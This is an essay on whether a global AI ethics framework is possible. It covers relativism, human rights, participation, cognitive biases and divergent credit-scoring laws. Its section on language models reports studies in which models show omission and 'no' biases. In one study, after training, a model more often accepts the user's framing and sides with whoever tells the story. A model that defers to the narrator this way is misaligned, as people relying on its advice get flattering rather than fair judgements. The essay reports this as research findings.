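Suppose two societies really do hold fundamentally incompatible views about privacy. Descriptive relativism would then be true of privacy, but normative relativism, the view that each society's standards are valid only for its own members, would not follow. To reach that conclusion, a relativist also has to assume that a standard cannot be valid for people who reject it.

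The view that a society's own standards are the only valid ones for it has implausible consequences. Many societies once accepted slavery, and on this view the first abolitionists were wrong to call it unjust until enough people agreed with them. It is more natural to say that those societies were mistaken. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, reviewed more than 800 works of social science and found that "fairness" and "privacy" can mean different things in different places. They add that this does not make all value systems equal, because some support human flourishing and others cause profound suffering.

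A relativist could argue more modestly that the absence of any universal moral truth best explains why moral disagreements have lasted so long. This is reasonable, but it depends on ruling out other explanations. Societies may share a value but apply it differently because their circumstances differ. For example, one country may ban lists of borrowers by ethnicity while its neighbour requires them, though both want to protect minorities. People may also disagree about facts, or defend practices that benefit them.

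An apparent cultural difference may have another cause. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a Mexican immigrant in California who rarely brought his HIV-positive son to the clinic. His doctor wanted to know which cultural beliefs were responsible, but an anthropologist found that the man, a bus driver, could not afford to miss work. Similarly, if rural borrowers accept a lender's terms only because no one else will lend to them, the lender might conclude that they do not care about privacy.

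A normative relativist also has to identify the society whose standards count. Hagerty and Rubinov discuss a Saudi government app that texted men when their female relatives travelled, at a time when women needed a guardian's consent to go abroad. Some Saudi women protested against the app. Calling it acceptable by Saudi standards would mean adopting the government's view and ignoring that of these women.

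Relativism also gives no general reason to be tolerant. If all standards are local, the rule against imposing values on other societies is local too, and a society that believes in spreading its values would do nothing wrong by its own standards. Someone who thinks ethical imperialism is wrong everywhere accepts at least one universal moral claim.

Cultural differences still affect whether people accept a framework. Coeckelbergh warns that non-Western countries may block the enforcement of global AI rules that they think disregard their values. These differences also matter in deciding what the framework should include. For example, a privacy rule that protects only individuals might let a lender use one trader's records to draw conclusions about her whole village. Ubuntu and Māori writers may have noticed this harm when the rule's drafters missed it.

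### Human rights as a common basis

Many people propose human rights as the common basis for AI ethics. UNESCO's recommendation lists them first among its values, and Chatham House, a British think tank, describes them as an existing and flexible baseline that AI governance has mostly overlooked. Hogenhout suggests a layered model in which core values based on human rights, such as dignity and autonomy, are global. Constitutional values, including privacy and equity, sit above them, followed by the values of particular groups and then those of individuals. The model leaves room for difference, but it puts autonomy in the layer that everyone is supposed to share, and ubuntu writers contest the idea of individual autonomy.

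Critics object that human rights are Western in origin or in application. Coeckelbergh accepts that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and that cultures that emphasise community may give less weight to individual rights. A Zambian participant in Oguine and colleagues' study complained that AI systems treat whatever matches Western values as good and the rest as bad. *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025) holds that the long-standing worry about neglecting local values applies equally to AI.

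The origin of an idea does not decide whether it is valid. Scholars in Baghdad did much to develop algebra, and that gives people in other cultures no reason to reject it. Human rights might still be wrong or incomplete, but a critic would have to show this by examining the content of those rights.

Human rights are not purely Western in origin. Jimoh names four diplomats instrumental in drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including Chang Peng-chun of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon. None of the four was African, and in 1948 only four African states belonged to the United Nations, one of them South Africa under its new apartheid government. But Jimoh notes that the declaration appeals to dignity and brotherhood, which one scholar counts among the main attributes of ubuntu. African states later adopted their own human rights charter, which omits privacy. Some scholars took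 this omission as evidence that African culture does not value privacy. Makulilo objects that most African constitutions at independence already protected it, as does the continent's later charter on children's rights.

States also seem to disagree less about the most basic rights than about others. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that governments accused of slavery, genocide or arbitrary killing rarely defend these acts as part of their culture. Culture matters more for other rights, but even there states often disagree about the priority of rights rather than their content. Public denials show only what governments are willing to defend, however. Most disputes about loan scoring also concern rights other than these most basic ones.

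In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong describes two ways governments can use culture as an excuse. They can say that the local culture lacks a value such as privacy, or that it upholds a conflicting one, such as state intervention. Hagerty and Rubinov report a similar case in Venezuela, where a cholera epidemic killed many people in an indigenous community. The health ministry had responded poorly to the treatable disease, but officials blamed "indigenous culture". Companies may be tempted to do the same. For example, a lender could claim that Kenyans do not mind sharing their contacts, despite the complaints about digital lenders in Kenya.

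An appeal to culture may be honest, even though such appeals can be abused. Wong himself argues that the human rights approach must take cultural values into account, for both philosophical and practical reasons. An advocate who ignores culture cannot explain why a particular appeal to it is a bad one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Looking Back to Forge Ahead* suggests that the need for privacy may be universal, while the ways people express it vary. If so, a government could adapt a privacy rule to local family life, but it couldn't claim that its citizens have no interest in privacy.

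Human rights would not resolve every case even if everyone accepted them. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the Universal Declaration is a shortcut that cannot replace ethics. The Declaration protects both privacy and equality but does not settle whether a lender should record ethnicity to check for discrimination. Dignity is also open to conflicting interpretations. Coeckelbergh cites work he co-wrote showing that people have invoked it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

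### Looking for common ground through dialogue

Coeckelbergh tries to avoid both relativism and a fixed universal list. He considers the theologian Hans Küng's proposal for a minimal global ethics of dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace, but thinks it does not fully answer the suspicion of imperialism. He is more sympathetic to the ethical pluralism of the information ethics scholars Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who hold that cultures can share some core values while interpreting them differently, and that people should find common ground by talking to each other instead of assuming it. Coeckelbergh adds the philosopher John Dewey's idea that ethics is a never-ending experiment. On this view, since AI is new, different societies' approaches could offer solutions.

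Dialogue is a plausible way to improve a framework, but it provides no way to settle disagreements that remain afterwards. The loan company would still need to know whether it may read call records next month. Dialogue also requires people to treat each other as equals who might be right, which is already a substantial moral commitment. The participants are also hard to describe. Coeckelbergh contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia, but Hagerty and Rubinov warn against treating a culture as a list of traits, because people within it disagree and their views change.

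Coeckelbergh thinks politics may be a greater barrier than culture. Nationalist governments compete over AI, demand control of their own data and withdraw from international bodies, which leaves fewer places for dialogue. He therefore adds an argument from self-interest that draws on Thomas Hobbes, who held that people need government to escape constant conflict. Even if their moral views never converged, states could accept a few AI rules because everyone would be worse off without them. Such rules might be stable only while they served the interests of powerful states.

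Finally, he argues that AI ethics focuses too much on humans and should also consider animals, ecosystems and future generations, as many Indigenous traditions do. A framework that included their interests might be better, but it would probably be harder to agree on, since secular regulators and companies would have to accept obligations that many of them do not recognise now.

### Who has a say

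Imposing an ethical framework can be wrong even if its content is right. This objection is about power, and it can be made even if relativism is false and everyone shares the same values. Gwagwa and colleagues argue that the search for universal principles is unhealthy while billions of people have no part in framing them. The organisations that write AI principles are unevenly spread across regions, which gives this complaint some basis.

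African constitutions provide an example. Makulilo cites the view that colonial governments put bills of rights into the constitutions of newly independent states to protect their white minorities. Most of these bills protected privacy. If that view is correct, people received a right worth having from authorities they had not chosen, largely for someone else's benefit. They could reasonably object to how they got that right and still want to keep it.

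Inviting more people to contribute does not necessarily give them a say in decisions. Oguine and colleagues warn of "participatory extraction", in which companies or international bodies use local knowledge to improve their systems without giving up any authority. If the loan company interviewed a hundred Zambian traders and then wrote its privacy rules in California, its product might improve, but the traders would have no more power than before. The Decolonial AI Manyfesto, which Mhlambi helped to draft, calls for marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures", as quoted by Stanford HAI.

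UNESCO's recommendation shows how hard it is to judge participation. Six of the 24 experts who drafted it came from Africa, and one of them, according to Yilma, wrote that the group added a clause on living in interconnected societies to incorporate ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. Yilma criticises the clause for stating the idea without explaining what it would require of anyone. African governments also draw on outside frameworks. Egypt's charter on responsible AI describes the country as the first Arab or African one to adhere to the OECD's principles, and Ghana's strategy includes plans to distribute guidance from the OECD and UNESCO. The documents alone don't show whether these governments chose the frameworks freely because they found the principles sensible, or because they have little influence over the technology they buy.

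The objection applies to national rules as well. A government may speak for its country at the UN without having consulted its poorest borrowers, its ethnic minorities or its women. In that case, replacing a global framework with a national one would only change who imposes the rules. Participation also cannot justify every rule. A majority might vote to let lenders refuse loans to a minority, and the people refused would still have grounds for complaint.

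Those who raise the objection usually rely on the principle that people should have a say in the rules that govern them. They appear to apply this principle to every society, so the objection is compatible with a universal framework, provided that the people subject to the framework help write it and can reject or change it.

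## How do cognitive biases affect ethical judgements about AI?

If the people who live under a framework help write it, its content will depend on judgements they make in surveys, hearings and meetings. Psychologists have found that such judgements can change for reasons that almost nobody would defend. Cognitive biases of this kind include framing effects, in which people judge the same options differently when they are described differently, and order effects, in which people judge the same cases differently when they see them in a different order.

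Bias could enter an AI framework through the public whose opinions it draws on, the experts who draft it, or the people who apply it. The evidence on these routes is uneven. Psychologists have measured framing effects in tens of thousands of people, but mostly with stories about epidemics. Very few studies have measured the biases of people who build AI systems.

### Public opinion and the wording of questions

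The best-known framing effect comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one that had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of participants who read about lives saved, but only 22 percent of those who read about deaths.

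*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. Where different people read each version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published literature, and adding estimates for 93 missing results reduced the effect to 0.22. As a rough guide, if half of people approved of a choice under one description, an effect of 0.50 would mean that about 69 percent approved under the other, and 0.22 would mean about 59 percent.

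Even the smaller effect could change the result of a close public consultation. A regulator could describe a loan-scoring system as approving 80 percent of reliable borrowers or as rejecting 20 percent of them, and the second description would probably get less support. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference in the framing effect between scenarios that put lives at risk (0.51) and those that did not (0.43), which suggests that framing could affect judgements about lending too. But only about a tenth of the results came from scenarios without a risk to life, and more than four-fifths came from the disease problem or modified versions of it.

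There is some direct evidence that wording affects judgements about AI. When Bigman and Gray reworded the option for self-driving cars to treat people equally, support for it fell on half of the questions.

Judgements can also depend on whether people see options separately or side by side. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants on sacrificing one person to save others. Participants who judged one case at a time thought it worse to kill someone directly to save many people than to kill someone indirectly to save a few. When they compared the two cases, the order reversed. A government that asks people about loan systems one at a time might therefore get a different ranking than if it asked them to compare the systems.

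### How many judgements would survive a change of wording?

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that framing effects are real but too weak to discredit moral judgement. One of her examples is an experiment about a man who lies to sell a defective car. Among participants who first read that the buyer was a stranger, 88 percent thought it worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66 percent of those who first read that the buyer was a friend. From this difference of 22 percentage points, she infers that 78 percent of people would have given the same answer in either order. The average across the studies she reviewed that found an effect was about 80 percent. She thinks this is probably reliable enough for people to trust a moral judgement until they find a reason to doubt it.

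McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how likely an individual is to change their mind. Suppose 60 percent of one group approve of a practice under one description and 40 percent of a similar group approve under another. The share of people whose answer depends on the description could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent, because people who change in opposite directions cancel each other out. Demaree-Cotton's 80 percent is therefore the most favourable reading of the studies she averaged. However, she left out the cases in which researchers found no effect, and including them would have raised the average.

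The two reviews also draw on different experiments. Demaree-Cotton excluded the disease problem because participants choose a programme but are not asked whether the choice is morally right. Most of the results that McDonald and colleagues combined came from that problem or its variants.

A better test is to show the same people both versions. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing effect this way, because they thought that comparing separate groups could not show the extent of the problem. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable, a more modest claim than that moral judgement is unreliable in general.

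Demaree-Cotton also points out that framing has less effect on strongly held opinions, and expects it to matter less in everyday moral questions than in strange dilemmas. Framing may still affect public consultations on AI. Many people have never considered whether a lender should use their call records, for example, so their opinions on it are probably weak.

Even strong framing effects would not necessarily make societies disagree. If Kenyans and Germans respond to wording in the same way, the same questionnaire will shift their answers in the same direction, and comparing them will still be fair. But if a translator turns "refused" into "not approved", the survey might show a cultural difference that the translation created. Framing is therefore a reason to distrust some measurements of moral disagreement, but it does not explain why societies disagree.

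### Approving of a rule and wanting an exemption

People can also support an ethical rule for others but prefer not to be subject to it themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants generally approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

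This finding is about AI, but it does not clearly show a bias. Someone can think that everyone should pay a tax and still prefer not to pay it, without contradicting themselves. It becomes a bias if self-interest changes what people believe is right, for example if car owners come to think that passengers' lives matter more. Either way, it is a practical problem for a framework, because a survey that asks only what cars should do will overestimate how willing people are to buy cars that do it.

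### Experts and the drafting of principles

Drafting committees usually include people trained in ethics, who might be expected to resist these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects.

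Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. In one version, Switch, someone diverted the boxcar towards one person. In the other, someone stopped it by pushing a person into its path or by pulling a lever that dropped them there. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the same act seemed slightly good or slightly bad depending on the order. The order affected philosophers no less than the other academics.

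The participants then considered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky programme when the description mentioned deaths, compared with 32 percent when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tried to reduce the order and framing effects. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long or more, but the effects were no smaller. Nor were they smaller among participants who were familiar with the problems, or who claimed to have expertise on them or to have held a stable opinion beforehand. In the small sample of 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came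 first and 56 percent did when it came second.

The philosophers may have been rational if they took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The descriptions would then not be equivalent, and it would make sense to choose the safe programme in the first case and the risky one in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts on framing should have known that the numbers were exact, and would then have shown a smaller effect. The wording also had less influence on the second problem that people saw, which the "at least" reading does not predict.

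The study's implications for AI frameworks are less clear, because the participants were not drafting one and answered alone, usually within a minute or two. A committee works for months, and its members can notice when a conclusion depends on how someone described a case, but they could also share the same bias and reinforce it. The study doesn't show which is more common, but it shows that hiring philosophers is not enough to prevent bias.

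Drafters also mostly write principles, whereas the strongest effects were on judgements about cases. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the order of cases changed philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect from 62 percent to 46 percent. This doctrine says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, but it found that the trolley cases philosophers had just read affected their views on whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them impersonally. An unusual opening example might therefore influence the principles a committee adopts, but the evidence is mixed.

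### Does negativity bias explain the emphasis on harm?

Jobin and colleagues suggest that negativity bias helps explain why more documents mention avoiding harm (60) than doing good (41). This is the most specific claim that a cognitive bias has shaped published AI principles, but the counts do not establish it.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. Their heading for avoiding harm also covers safety and security, which nearly any guideline on a technology would mention. The purpose of the documents could also contribute. A company can describe the benefits of its loan system in its advertising, so it may use its ethics guidelines to discuss what could go wrong. It can also be sued for causing harm, but rarely for doing less good than it could have.

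The emphasis on harm may also be a considered moral view. Many people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. A lender that ruins a borrower by publishing her debts seems to act worse than one that never opens a branch in her village. Someone who holds this view would put avoiding harm first even without a negativity bias.

Researchers could test whether negativity bias explains the guidelines by presenting the same facts to drafters as either a loss or a missed gain and seeing whether their priorities change. Without such a test, negativity bias is a reasonable guess, but the other explanations are at least as plausible.

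### People who apply the principles

Developers and managers hold much of the power to interpret a principle. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, argues that AI ethics has neglected the psychological forces that stop people from acting on their values. He calls these limits "bounded ethicality", a term from behavioural ethics.

Self-serving bias leads people to think too well of themselves and to blame others when things go wrong. If people rate how ethical they are compared with others on a scale from 0 to 100, the average should be 50, but it is higher. Hagendorff suggests that AI developers may likewise blame others for errors in their systems. For example, the loan company could blame a high rate of wrongful refusals on the lender's data. It could also adopt the cheapest definition of fairness and sincerely believe that it is the best one. That would be bias rather than ethics washing,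 because the belief is sincere.

In-group favouritism is the tendency to sympathise more with people who share one's culture, organisation, gender or skin colour. For example, Hagendorff says that developers take harm from AI less seriously when it affects clickworkers in South-east Asia, who do small online tasks for a living, than when it affects people like themselves. Engineers in California could similarly underestimate what a refused loan means to a trader in Zambia. Moral disengagement, through which people switch off their own moral standards, may make this easier. One way people do this is by using euphemisms, such as "false positive" for a reliable borrower who was refused a loan.

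All this is plausible, but Hagendorff relies on general psychology and does not measure these biases in developers. His evidence on the effects of money also includes priming experiments, which test whether a small cue changes people's behaviour. Knobe (2025) points out in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that priming research in social psychology has had major replication failures. These failures do not affect the evidence on self-serving bias or in-group favouritism, but they are a reason not to accept the whole list.

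Studies of AI practitioners often point to incentives rather than cognitive bias. An unbiased developer could still skip a fairness test to meet a deadline. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems. They described organisations that put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection and enforced ethical standards inconsistently. Nine interviews cannot show how common this is, and they do not measure cognitive bias.

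Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving developers cases that differ only in whether the harm falls on people like themselves or on strangers, or in whether a rule helps or hurts their employer. If their judgements changed even when they had plenty of time, bias would be the better explanation.

Self-serving bias could explain more moral disagreement than framing does, because it leads each party towards a different view. Lenders and borrowers may each sincerely think that fairness requires the rule that benefits them. The same could happen between a country that exports AI and one that imports it. Yet of the biases that might obstruct a framework, this is one of the least measured in AI research.

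### Could AI give more consistent judgements?

A language model advising people who draft or apply a framework can reproduce human biases because it learns from human writing, even though it has no salary to protect and does not get tired. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models on judgement and decision problems written by psychologists and found answers consistent with a cognitive bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases.

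The best-known study of moral bias tested models that are now old. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they more often preferred to do nothing. A second study, with 490 participants, found the same result and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question.

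This second bias can reverse a model's advice. Suppose a loan officer discovers that an AI system has wrongly refused a borrower. One user asks a model whether the officer should report the error, and another asks whether the officer should keep quiet about it. If the model answers "no" to both, it has advised the first user against reporting the error and the second in favour of it.

Newer tests show that the problem varies widely between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) presents 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver stops him. A model that consistently favours putting the deer down should answer "yes" to asking the friend and "no" to stopping him. Answering "no" both times favours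 inaction, even though the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, chose inaction both times in 55.0 percent of dilemmas, and GPT-4o mini did so in 45.0 percent. The figure was 25.2 percent for GLM-4.6, 17.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.9 percent for Grok 4.3 and 6.0 percent for GPT-4o. A model with a low figure can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction both times in only 6.3 percent of dilemmas but chose to intervene both times in 22.7 percent.

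These rates overstate how often the bias would occur in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas likely to reveal it. Five of the models averaged 16.6 percent on the selected dilemmas and 7.5 percent on a random sample of the original pool. In the three model families where they compared a smaller model with a larger one, the larger model chose inaction less often. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the results don't show how the best current models behave.

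The point of view from which a story is told can affect a language model's moral judgement more than small edits do. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, changed the verdict in 7.5 percent of cases, about as often as verdicts varied without any edit. Telling the same facts from a different point of view changed the verdict in 24.3 percent.

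The instructions had an even larger effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three ways of asking for a judgement, a model gave the same verdict under all three in only 35.7 percent of cases. If the loan company used such a model to decide appeals, the result could depend on how well an applicant told her story and how a programmer designed the form.

It is not clear that models are more biased than people overall. Cheung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias in the models they tested than in people, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes whether order and wording effects are larger in models as unsettled. Inconsistencies are also easier to find in a model than in a person, because researchers can ask it both versions of a question in separate conversations, so that its first answer cannot influence the second. A government could use models to look for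 wording problems in a draft consultation, and then test the doubtful questions on people.

### When is a bias really a value?

Calling something a bias assumes that it ought not to influence the judgement, which is sometimes the point in dispute. Psychologists define omission bias as judging a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, but many ethicists think that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. On their view, someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may be following a principle rather than showing a bias.

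The paired dilemmas in *OMIT the Action* distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference about the outcome, since a model that favours saving the deer will recommend saving it in both versions. But they do not show whether a preference for inaction is a bias, because someone who believes that intervening needs special justification could also answer "no" both times. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

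Omission bias also differs from status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. *CogBias* (2026) cites experiments that separated the two. They favour different choices when keeping things the same requires action. Suppose the loan system's licence will expire unless a regulator renews it. Omission bias would favour letting it expire, while status quo bias would favour renewing it. A regulator who let the licence expire might be biased against acting, or might have a good reason to think the system is harmful.

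A useful test for bias is whether people would still defend an influence on their judgement once they knew about it. Hardly anyone thinks that it matters morally whether a question invites the answer "yes" or "no", so the tendency to answer "no" is clearly a bias. But people can openly state the distinction between killing and letting die, give reasons for it and apply it to new cases, even when doing so is against their interests. The distinction may still be wrong, but it is a moral view that a framework has to address with arguments.

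Philosophers disagree about whether some cases count as framing effects. In a few of the experiments that Demaree-Cotton reviewed, participants judged an act differently depending on whether the person in the story was "you" or "John". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, counts this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton doubts it, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about John's, and these could be morally relevant.

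Knobe thinks that framing effects may come from stable intuitions that contradict each other, rather than from unstable judgements. In the disease problem, he finds the safe option right under one description and the risky option right under the other, but also thinks that the description cannot make a difference. All three intuitions persist when he considers them together, much as a visual illusion persists after someone has explained it. If he is right, telling people about a framing effect will not show them whether to take the risk.

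In-group favouritism raises the same problem. Hagendorff treats it as a bias, but where people see helping relatives as a duty, a loan officer's family might call him loyal for favouring his cousin. Xu, Zhu and Yan found that all nine language models they tested showed preferences about protected characteristics in ethical dilemmas, and that open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. Whether this is a bias depends on whether fairness means ignoring group membership or compensating for disadvantage.

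People designing an ethical framework therefore cannot remove every bias before they deal with moral disagreement. They can remove influences that nobody defends, such as the order in which questions are asked. But they cannot identify other influences as biases until they agree on what should affect a moral judgement.

### What reduces bias?

Some obvious remedies for bias have performed badly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that neither expertise nor enforced reflection reduced order and framing effects. Philosophers who already knew about framing were just as susceptible to it, which casts doubt on Hagendorff's proposal to begin by teaching AI practitioners about psychological biases. He also proposes other measures, such as hiring a more diverse workforce, but evidence is lacking that these reduce self-serving bias or in-group favouritism in AI teams. He warns that rewards and punishments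 can backfire, because people may treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule.

Changing how a survey is run may be more effective than trying to make respondents less biased. A regulator could give each half of the respondents a different version of a question, randomise the order of the cases, and publish the results for each version separately. This would show whether a majority depended on the wording. If 58 percent supported the loan system under one description and 45 percent under the other, the regulator would know that the public had not given a clear answer.

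For language models, researchers have tested remedies directly. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the instructions on eight models, with these average results:

| Instruction to the model | Inaction both times | Intervention both times | Consistent about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
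| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reverse situation, then answer | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Two of the remedies made the models' judgements worse. Considering the opposite, a technique psychologists developed to improve human judgement, increased the models' preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model asked for an early answer tends to choose inaction and then justify it. The two helpful instructions also had a drawback, since some of the improvement came from models choosing to intervene both times. They did not help every model equally either, and stating a principle first raised the rate of inaction in Llama 3.1 8B from 49.1 to 89.6 percent.

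Training can have similar side effects. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 percent of pairs before training and 6.6 percent after. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a situation more often, in 7.5 percent of cases, up from 5.2 percent. It was also almost as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story, even when the two people in a conflict each gave their own account.

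## Why do laws on AI diverge, and is the cause ethical disagreement?

Whatever people think of loan scoring, the company has to obey the law in each of its markets, and those laws differ. Some of the differences come from values, but legislators also respond to businesses and rival countries, and they build on existing statutes. A difference in law is therefore weak evidence that societies disagree morally about AI until someone has checked the other causes.

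The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves most others lightly regulated. China has separate rules for different types of online service, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, as well as a general data protection law. The United States has no general federal AI statute, so lenders follow credit law and whatever their state adds. A June 2026 presidential order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, but it does not deal with credit scores. South Korea was the first country to combine a national AI strategy, industrial policy and regulation in one statute, according to *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) from the American think tank ITIF.

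### The loan system under four sets of laws

All four places allow the system. China is probably the hardest to enter, because a company needs a central bank licence to run a personal credit-reporting business and very few have one. A foreign scoring company would probably have to work through a licence holder. China's central bank also forbids credit agencies from scoring people on factors unrelated to credit.

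The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a company that sells a credit-scoring system will have to manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The EU's revised consumer credit directive also bars lenders from taking data on borrowers from social networks. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar category, "high-impact" AI, which includes loan assessments, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). In the United States, the company needs no federal approval to sell the system.

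Suppose the system refuses an applicant in each place. American federal law entitles her to the specific main reasons. If she lives in Colorado, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will also require the lender, from January 2027, to tell applicants in advance that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender will have to describe in plain language the part the system played. The applicant will also be able to ask a person to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

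A Korean applicant can ask whether her credit assessment was automated, what the result was, which criteria mattered most and what data went into it. Under the *Credit Information Use and Protection Act*, as amended in 2020, she can also submit information in her favour, or demand a recalculation if the data was wrong. But people rarely use rights they don't know about, and three years later the financial supervisor was still planning to have banks mention these rights in their loan documents, as Bu reported in *Exercise Your Right to Respond to Personal Credit Evaluation*.

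In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and to human intervention. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the scoring company cannot leave these duties to the lender. China's data protection law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse one made only by automated means.

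The laws differ more on what counts as discrimination. Suppose the system lowers the score of anyone who often changes SIM cards, and members of one ethnic minority do this more than other people. In the EU, this could be indirect discrimination even if nobody at the lender meant to disadvantage them, and the lender would have to show that the rule was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as avoiding defaults.

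American federal credit rules contained a similar idea, called disparate impact, for nearly 50 years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these rules, removed it in April 2026, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains. On the agency's reading, members of the minority would now have to show that the lender treated them differently because of their ethnicity. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept this reading.

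Korea's financial consumer law prohibits unfair discrimination in contract terms on grounds such as sex, disability, social status and education. American credit law does not list education, so a lender there can generally count a degree in the applicant's favour. China's data protection law requires automated decisions to be fair and prohibits unreasonable price differences, but it does not set a test for unequal effects on groups. None of these laws specifies which statistical measure of fairness the company should equalise.

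Several authorities share enforcement in each place. In the EU, financial supervisors will apply the AI Act to banks, while data protection authorities apply the GDPR. China's internet regulator coordinates data protection, and its central bank supervises credit agencies. In Korea, the science ministry is responsible for the AI law and the financial authorities for credit law. In the United States, the CFPB shares enforcement with other agencies, and refused applicants can sue under federal credit law. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce that state's new law. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first budget year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

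Several of these duties do not apply yet:

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for credit scoring | postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| EU consumer credit directive | member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 |
| US federal credit rule without disparate impact | in effect since 21 July 2026 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | due to start on 1 January 2027 |
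| South Korea's AI Basic Act | in force since 22 January 2026, with most fines and investigations deferred for at least a year |
| South Korea's right to an explanation of a credit score | in force since 2020 |
| China's data protection law | in force since November 2021 |

The EU dates come from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the details of Korea's grace period come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. Colorado's date is uncertain because, as LawFuel reported in mid-2026, a court had suspended enforcement of both the old and new Colorado laws while it considered a challenge by the AI company xAI.

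### Similar values, different laws

If moral values explained most of the divergence, places with similar values would tend to have similar laws, and places with different values would not. The refused applicant's case does not fit this pattern. China and the EU differ greatly in their political values, yet both give her a right to an explanation and some protection against decisions made entirely by machine. The United States and the EU both say they oppose discrimination in lending, yet they now disagree about the SIM card rule. Descriptions of national approaches often link laws to values. Radanliev (2025), in *AI Ethics*, associates the EU with individual rights, the United States with innovation and flexible guidelines, and China with state security and social harmony. These descriptions fit many policy documents, but they are a poor guide to her case.

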